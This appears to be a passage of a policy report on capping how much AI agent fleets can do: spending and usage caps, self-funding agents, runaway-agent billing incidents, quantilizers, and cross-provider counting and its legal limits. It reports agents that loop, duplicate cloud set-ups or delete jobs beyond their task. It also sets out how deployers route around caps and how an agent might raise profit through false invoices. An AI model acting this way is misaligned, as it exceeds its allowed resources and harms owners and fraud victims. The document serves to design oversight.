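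Suppose that a cap today allows exactly 200 copies of the firm's agent, and that the yearly gain applies fully to running them:

| Yearly gain | Copies after one year | Copies after two years | Cost of a HAWK-sized project after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 200 | 200 | $100,000 |
| 2.4 times (smaller models only) | 490 | 1,200 | $16,700 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1,200 | 7,200 | $2,800 |
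| 50 times (high end) | 10,000 | 500,000 | $40 |

On the central estimate, a customer with a $500 monthly cap could afford the HAWK-sized project in six months rather than 17 years.

A cap in dollars loosens even faster if hardware also gets cheaper. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would let a dollar go 7.8 times as far each year, or about 61 times as far over two years. Some past falls in cost have been steeper, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a figure of 280-fold over two years. A cap in tokens holds the amount of text constant, but a better model can do more with each token.

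Whoever sets the cap could lower it every year to compensate, but with a range from 1 to 50, they would be guessing at the rate. If they cut the cap sixfold and the true gain was small, a hospital would lose most of its allowance for no good reason. Cheaper models also help defenders, since the designers of the next HAWK can use them to look for flaws before submitting it. The growth in the table therefore overstates the growth in harm, though this doesn't help someone who receives six times as many unwanted sales letters.

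### An agent that pays its own way

Caps on money face another difficulty, because a successful agent earns more of it. Suppose the firm gives one agent $500 and tells it to reinvest everything. Each month the agent spends all it has on models, advertising and hosting, and takes in 20 per cent more than it spent. After *n* months it has

$500 × 1.2ⁿ.

Suppose an outside party limits the same agent to $500 of spending a month, whatever it earns. The agent makes $100 a month in profit and can't use it.

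| Time | Available to spend each month, no cap | Cash on hand under the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $500 |
| 1 year | $4,458 | $1,700 |
| 2 years | $39,700 | $2,900 |
| 3 years | $354,000 | $4,100 |

Over the three years, the uncapped agent spends about $1.77 million and the capped one spends $18,000. The fixed cap makes growth linear instead of exponential, which is the best evidence for the third premise.

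A spending cap restricts the agent only if it doesn't rise with the agent's income. A rule that let the agent spend up to its previous month's earnings would never restrict it, because it has no other money to spend. Provider tiers that rise with a customer's purchases have a similar weakness. A small wallet balance limits total spending only if the agent's earnings go somewhere else. If customers pay straight into the wallet, the agent can refill it without anyone's approval.

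A fixed spending cap also doesn't limit profit. Profit under the cap is $500 times the monthly rate of return, and the agent can still look for a higher return. If it raises the return from 20 per cent to 200, its monthly profit rises from $100 to $1,000 with no extra spending. False invoices would be one way to do this.

The 20 per cent return is an assumption, and agents have often done much worse. The five businesses that GPT-6.2 Astra ran in the Andon Labs test sold nothing. An agent that loses 20 per cent a month turns $500 into $34 in a year and needs no outside limit to stop it growing. The cap matters for agents that succeed, and their owners have the best reason to ask for a higher cap.

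### Where caps work well

Most deployers are not trying to get round a limit, but their agents can still run up large bills by mistake. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), a technology editor at the news site Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project before a trip to Europe. The agent got into a loop on a computer at home, reviewing the same data over and over. The account automatically bought more credit, $5 at a time and sometimes more than 20 times a day, until the bill reached nearly $500. OpenAI gave no refund. Albergotti had never set a limit on the automatic purchases, and a $50 limit would have saved about $450.

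Companies can lose money much faster. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays a case from the security company Mandiant, in which an accounting agent stuck in a loop made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress. The agent was spending at least $833 a minute, so a $500 cap would have stopped it in about 36 seconds. A limit of 4,000 requests a minute would not have affected it, since it made only a few hundred a minute.

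These figures assume that whoever enforces the cap knows the current total. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and told it to scan a small hobbyist network. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large machines and then repeatedly duplicated the whole set-up. The operator found out a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the charge to $1,894. People who knew the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

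Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget controls use that data. The most a runaway agent can spend is then roughly

cap + spending rate × delay.

With a 24-hour delay, the accounting agent could have spent about $1.2 million before a $500 cap took effect. Microsoft similarly argues that a monthly budget can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only afterwards. This is true of caps that rely on a late bill, but less true of those that model providers check before each call.

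Whoever enforces the cap also has to keep a single total. When Microsoft tested TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agents, two agents were supposed to share a $2 budget. Each ran in a separate process with its own counter, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by making both agents use the same ledger. In 27 trials, the finished system cut the average cost of a run by 79 per cent, and the share of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 67 to 96 per cent. These are small, cheap tests of the company's own product, but they suggest that much of what agents spend is waste that a cap can remove without harming the work.

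A cap works best when it counts the actions that do the damage. After the accidental deletions at Anthropic, a neighbouring team limited how many items of each kind anyone could delete per hour in each part of the system. A person can override the limit in an emergency, but an agent can't. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the agent after it had deleted a few tens of jobs instead of 200. Some of those jobs might still have been unrecoverable, so Malhotra wants a second person to approve deletions beyond the cap.

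Counting also reveals patterns that no single action shows. Another of the team's agents opened an investigation each time a software test failed. One morning the hourly number rose far above normal and set off an alert. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens had the same cause, so the agent was repeating its own work. A spending threshold could serve the same purpose. If a bank reviewed every agent that spent more than $5,000 a month, it would review the self-funding agent after 13 months, and a person could look into the agent's business before it grew very large.

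The engineers could not tell from the alert whether the agent was doing good work, and the bank would not be able to tell from a spending total whether the invoices were honest. Microsoft makes the same point about TokenOps, which can stop an agent for spending too much but not for being wrong. Stopping an agent halfway through useful work can also do harm.

### Asking for less in the goal itself

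An older line of research tries to limit the goal directly. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), the economist Herbert Simon argued that living things with limited information generally "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An agent could do the same by accepting any plan it expects to earn $2,000.

Such an agent has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one, since both pass the test. If the first plan it thinks of is to send false invoices, it can settle on that. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, therefore treat "mild optimisation" as an open research problem. They want a system that pursues its goal without trying too hard and stops once it has done fairly well, instead of using ever more resources to improve the result.

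Taylor (2016) proposed a more precise version in *Quantilizers*. The designer starts with a range of plans that are normally safe, such as those that ordinary businesspeople would try, and the probability of each. The agent ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth. Taylor proves that if plans drawn from the original range do harm *H* on average, the agent's choice does at most *H*/*q* on average. An agent with *q* = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the people it imitates. The guarantee depends on the original range being safe, so it is worth little in a trade where fraud is common.

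The guarantee also applies to one choice at a time. If the firm's agents make *N* such choices, the bound becomes

expected total harm ≤ *N* × *H* / *q*.

If *H* is $10 and *q* is 0.1, one choice does at most $100 of harm on average. Two hundred copies that each choose a plan every day for 30 days make 6,000 choices, which raises the bound to $600,000. A mild goal and a cap on activity work better together than either does alone, because the goal limits the harm per choice and the cap limits the number of choices, *N*. But a deployer's scaffold can give an agent the same task again a second after it has earned its $2,000. A provider or bank can enforce a limit on *N* from outside, but it has no comparable way to enforce *q* on a deployer that builds its own agent.

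## How the limits combine against a deployer who wants to avoid them

How much the firm's agents can do depends on several outside parties at once, and their limits combine in two ways.

If an agent has to pass every limit, the tightest one determines how much it can do. Suppose a firm's model quota is enough to write 100,000 sales letters a month, but its mail account can send only 5,000. Doubling the model quota would not let the firm send more. If the agent can choose among several routes, the limits on those routes add together. If the firm had accounts at four mail companies that each allowed 5,000 letters a month, it could send 20,000.

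Most real cases mix the two. Each route can carry only as much as its own tightest limit allows. If all the routes then have to pass a shared limit *S*, such as a bank's,

total activity = the smaller of *S* and the sum of the tightest limits on each route.

The same arithmetic applies to water pipes. In 1956, the mathematicians Ford and Fulkerson proved that the most a network can carry between two points equals the smallest combined capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate those points. Tightening a limit outside this bottleneck doesn't reduce that maximum unless it creates a smaller bottleneck.

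A deployer who has to get past three limits pays to avoid all three, while one with a choice of routes pays only for the cheapest. If a borrowed identity costs $100, a second bank account $50 and an extra model account $20, the firm pays $170 at a provider that makes all three necessary, but $70 at one that doesn't check identities. The cost of avoiding the limits therefore depends on the easiest route. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it strengthened the checks there.

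### One account, ten accounts and a server

Suppose every provider caps each account at $1,000 a month, as Anthropic does on its Build tier, and the firm's bank lets its agents spend $5,000 a month in total. One copy of the agent uses $1,296 of Claude Opus 5.5 output a month, and the other providers charge the same.

With one account, the firm can spend $1,000, which keeps a single copy running for about 23 days. The bank's limit has no effect.

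The allowances on ten accounts at three providers (four at one and three at each of the others) add up to $10,000. But the firm pays for all ten accounts from one bank account, so the $5,000 limit caps its total spending and it can run 3.9 copies.

The firm then buys a server with eight B300 chips and uses it to run an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best. At the speed Spheron measured, the server can support about 83 copies. The bank's limit on the agents' spending doesn't cover equipment the owners buy, so these copies add to the existing ones and bring the total to 87.

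Starting from each of these positions, one added control has the following effect on the number of copies:

| Added control | One account | Ten accounts | Ten accounts and a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.9 | 87 |
| Providers halve the cap on each account | 0.4 | 3.9 | 87 |
| The provider with the most accounts bans the firm | 0 | 3.9 | 87 |
| The bank halves its limit | 0.8 | 1.9 | 85 |
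| Each provider links the firm's accounts under one $1,000 cap | 0.8 | 2.3 | 85 |
| The three providers enforce one $1,000 total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84 |
| Someone shuts down the server | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Halving the account caps would severely restrict customers with one account, but it would not reduce what the firm can spend, because its ten caps of $500 would still add up to the bank's $5,000 limit. A ban by one provider would not reduce it either, because the six remaining accounts allow $6,000. Once the firm has its own server, the providers and the bank together control fewer than four of the 87 copies.

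The bank's limit would constrain the firm again if it had to pay the server's rent, about $38,800 a month, from the same $5,000. An account at a second bank with the same limit would weaken the constraint by letting the firm spend $10,000 in total and run 7.7 copies on its model accounts.

### Which deployers each mechanism holds

A careless deployer isn't looking for another route, so the tightest limit on its current route is enough to restrain it. A competitive deployer uses every route openly on sale, so its total limit is the sum of the limits on those routes. An adversarial deployer adds to that total by using resellers, borrowed identities and shell companies.

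| Mechanism | Careless | Competitive | Adversarial | Route that remains | What would close it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's rate limit | Slows the loss | No | No | Running for longer | A cap on total use | Large projects stop midway |
| Provider's spending cap | Yes, on low tiers | Until it qualifies for a higher tier | No | More accounts, other providers | One total per customer across providers | Reviews and delays for large customers |
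| Identity checks and account linking | Little effect | Yes, if each company gets one quota | Raises the price | Resellers, borrowed identities | The same checks at every seller | Less anonymity, wrongful bans |
| Wallet limit that the customer sets | Yes, if switched on | No | No | Raising the limit | A limit that banks set and share | Delays to ordinary automated payments |
| Agent identifiers | Help others find the owner | Yes, where counterparties count by principal | Weak | Posing as a human, borrowed identifiers | Refusing unidentified visitors | Less privacy, more checks on people |
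| Limits on chips | Little effect | Only for very large fleets | Only for very large fleets | Small rentals, chips already owned | Identity checks on small rentals, licences inside chips | Paperwork, risk of mistaken shutdowns |

Identity checks don't stop a loop that a deployer forgot to turn off. They work best against the competitive deployer, because a company with staff, customers and a reputation can't easily pass as someone else. Agent identifiers can limit such a company for the same reason, provided that counterparties count all of its agents together.

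No row has a plain "yes" for the adversarial deployer. Each mechanism leaves at least one substitute, and a deployer needs only one that is cheap enough. Closing off the substitutes requires several parties to act together: providers that warn one another about accounts, someone who adds up a customer's use across providers, and counterparties that turn away unidentified agents.

### Warnings between providers

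American AI companies already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. It does not list how much each customer uses. In February 2026, the forum's *Progress Update* announced plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

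Three of the founders also use the forum to detect competitors who copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They look for activity like the networks of false accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

Shared warnings can greatly change the odds for a deployer with accounts at several companies. Suppose each of three providers has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the firm in a given month, independently of the others. If they don't share, the chance that the firm loses all its accounts that month is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If one detection leads all three to ban it, the chance is

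1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

But warnings only help against a customer who has broken a rule. If the firm holds one legitimate account at each of three providers, it has three quotas, and none of the providers has anything to report.

### A total counted across providers

Limiting such a customer requires someone to add up the spending on all three accounts. Credit bureaus do something similar for lenders by collecting what each borrower owes at different banks. A bureau for model use could receive each customer's spending from every provider and report only whether the customer is above a limit.

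The bureau would need a way to match a customer across providers, which works only if all of them verify identities to the same standard. A registry like the pseudonymous one that Hadfield's workshop designed could do the matching without revealing names. The bureau would also need a common unit, such as dollars, and frequent reports from providers. If they reported only once a day, the firm's 200 copies could overshoot the limit by up to $8,640.

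The count would also have to include cloud companies that sell the same models, and resellers would have to pass on who their customers are. A reseller that reported 500 customers as one would quickly use up its own limit. But it could avoid the limit by registering itself as 500 separate customers, so the identity check is again the weak point.

A less demanding step would be for AI companies to publish totals without identifying anyone. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how people and agents use a company's released models, how often misuse occurs and how the company uses the models itself. Most of the data already exists, and companies might publish the cards every quarter, with auditors or regulators able to see more than the public. The cards could show that agent activity had doubled since the spring, but not that one firm was responsible for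 a tenth of it.

### Counterparties with no substitute

Refusing unidentified agents works only where the agent can't go elsewhere. If one web shop turns the firm's agents away, they can buy from another. But a sales email to a particular person has to go through that person's email provider, whichever service sends it. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment could replace its own email service when it reached a limit, but it couldn't replace the recipients' providers. Those providers can count the emails from all of the firm's senders if they can tell that the senders belong to the same firm. The bank that holds a victim's savings and the registry that issues web addresses under a country's domain are similarly hard to avoid.

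Even there, refusal has drawbacks. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare's July 2026 report that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans. Much automated traffic is welcome, such as a search engine's visits or a blind person's reading software. A mail company that rejected every unsigned automated message could block password resets and hospital reminders until the senders updated their systems. Counterparties could first apply the rule to actions that are rare and hard to reverse, and give senders notice before extending it.

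### Competition law

American antitrust law treats sharing warnings very differently from agreeing on a cap. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for warnings about AI misuse, but not necessarily for coordination on output or the pace of development. A list of fraudulent accounts resembles threat data, but a joint rule that no customer may run more than 20 copies of an agent is an agreement among competitors to sell less.

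Customers could challenge such a rule in court. On September 18, 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements the companies' leaders made on one day. A written cap on customers' use would be much easier to prove.

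A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' views, cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to weigh that argument against the loss of competition.

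Most of the Chamber's contributors oppose an exemption for AI companies, but many would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was also wary, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use it to keep out smaller ones. A bureau for model use could also keep out smaller companies if its founders set the fees or shut out new providers. The usual remedy is to admit every provider on equal terms and let each one decide what to do with the bureau's reply.

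Giving the count to a neutral company does not remove the risk. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes how a shared platform can help competitors coordinate when they feed it confidential data. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is based on that concern. A bureau that replies only "above" or "below" discloses much less than one that tells a provider how much its customers buy from rivals.

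Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to ICLE, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The agencies extended the deadline for comments on new guidelines to May 21, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). ICLE wants them to presume that most collaborations are lawful if the partners together hold at most 20 per cent of the market, but the leading model providers would probably exceed that combined share. State attorneys general reject such fixed thresholds for information sharing, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Mondaq notes that federal guidance would not stop private lawsuits either.

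Companies would face less legal risk if a legislature set the cap, since each would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber's contributors prefers advance regulation, arguing that the big developers' incentives don't lead them to protect the public.

### Privacy and borders

A bureau would collect sensitive facts even if it never saw a prompt. A sudden rise in a company's model spending could reveal a new product, and a rise in a newspaper's could reveal an investigation. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, told the FTC that privacy risks increase when companies combine and match their data, and it recommends collecting as little as possible. The bureau could follow this advice by counting only customers who spend at least, say, $5,000 a month with a single provider, storing one running total for each and deleting it when the month ends. But a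 firm could then spend $4,900 at each of ten providers, or $49,000 in total, without being counted.

A deployer can also get around a limit by buying from a provider abroad. If American providers held the firm to $1,000 a month in total and a foreign provider sold it $200,000 worth, the firm's total would be $201,000. A limit applied inside the country can cover both domestic and foreign spending. The firm's bank handles payments to foreign providers too, so a bank limit of $5,000 would apply wherever the model ran. A multinational could still avoid the bank limit by having a foreign subsidiary pay. Blocking all payments to foreign providers would harm honest customers, including those who choose a provider abroad because it is cheaper or works better in their language.

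Reid and colleagues find that control moves away from the deploying organisation as its agents begin to deal with strangers on the open internet. They identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. One example is a count that works only for providers who choose to join, because a provider that stays out can advertise that it does no counting.

### Who holds the switch

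Joint enforcement lets somebody cut a customer off everywhere. Sharing warnings works better against the firm, but it also makes mistakes worse for everyone else. Suppose each of three providers wrongly bans one honest customer in 1,000, independently of the others. If each ban applies only at the provider that issued it, the chance that a given honest customer loses all three is one in a billion. If every ban applies at all three, the chance rises to about 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 customers in every million.

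A government could also abuse the bureau deliberately, by pressing it to block an opposition party's campaign, and the largest providers could use it against a customer that was becoming a competitor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies want to launch a standards body, free of government oversight, by early 2027. If such a body also did enforcement, the companies that wrote the rules would decide who had broken them. The lead lawyer in the subscribers' lawsuit objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

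Dividing the work would reduce these dangers. The bureau could keep totals without being able to suspend anyone, each provider could make its own decision, and an outside body could hear appeals. Blocks could expire after a week unless a person renewed them. These safeguards would also give an adversarial deployer more time. If a customer could keep working during a 14-day appeal, the firm could get about $121,000 worth of output from its 200 copies before the decision. Freezing a disputed account at its previous month's level might be a fair compromise, since it would let a hospital keep running and stop a new swarm from growing.

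### What providers earn from more use

The companies began exchanging warnings about copying partly to protect their own income. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by American officials that unauthorised distillation costs the laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year. A cap on paying customers would instead reduce the companies' income. If a provider held the firm to 20 copies instead of 200, it would give up about $233,000 of the firm's $259,000 in monthly payments.

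Providers have been raising their limits. In 2026, Anthropic raised Claude's usage limits and announced a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. A quota meant to ration scarce servers loses its purpose when the provider gets more of them, even if the agents' effect on other people has not changed.

Providers have some commercial reasons for restraint. If a swarm sent false invoices on a massive scale, it would damage the reputation of the company whose model wrote them, and victims might sue that company. But these consequences are uncertain and would come late, while the firm running the swarm pays the provider every month. A provider that lowered its cap alone would also lose the firm to a rival, so even one that wanted a lower cap would have reason to wait for a rule that bound all providers.

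### What the law requires so far

The main laws on advanced AI do not set such a rule. California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't limit how many tokens developers may sell or how many agents a customer may run. The firm has no duties under the law because it has not trained a model.

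The law's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude most harm from a fleet like the firm's. A single incident has to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Bottleneck Labs invoices averaged $247, so about four million people would have to pay before the loss reached $1 billion, and a court might not treat all those payments as one incident.

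SB 53 could give a voluntary cap legal force, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. If the framework limited each customer's total use, exceeding the limit would break the law. But the developer could change the framework at any time, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mainly covers transparency, reporting and disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first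 violation and $3 million for later ones.

In New York, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The condition depends on whether the developer has filed and paid, not on how much the model is used. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, but a cap on use would go well beyond disclosure, and developers would probably contest it.

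The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also does not set a cap. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is a reason to treat a model as high-impact, which can bring these duties into force. A provider could propose a quota on each customer's agents as one way to reduce risk, but it may propose other measures instead.
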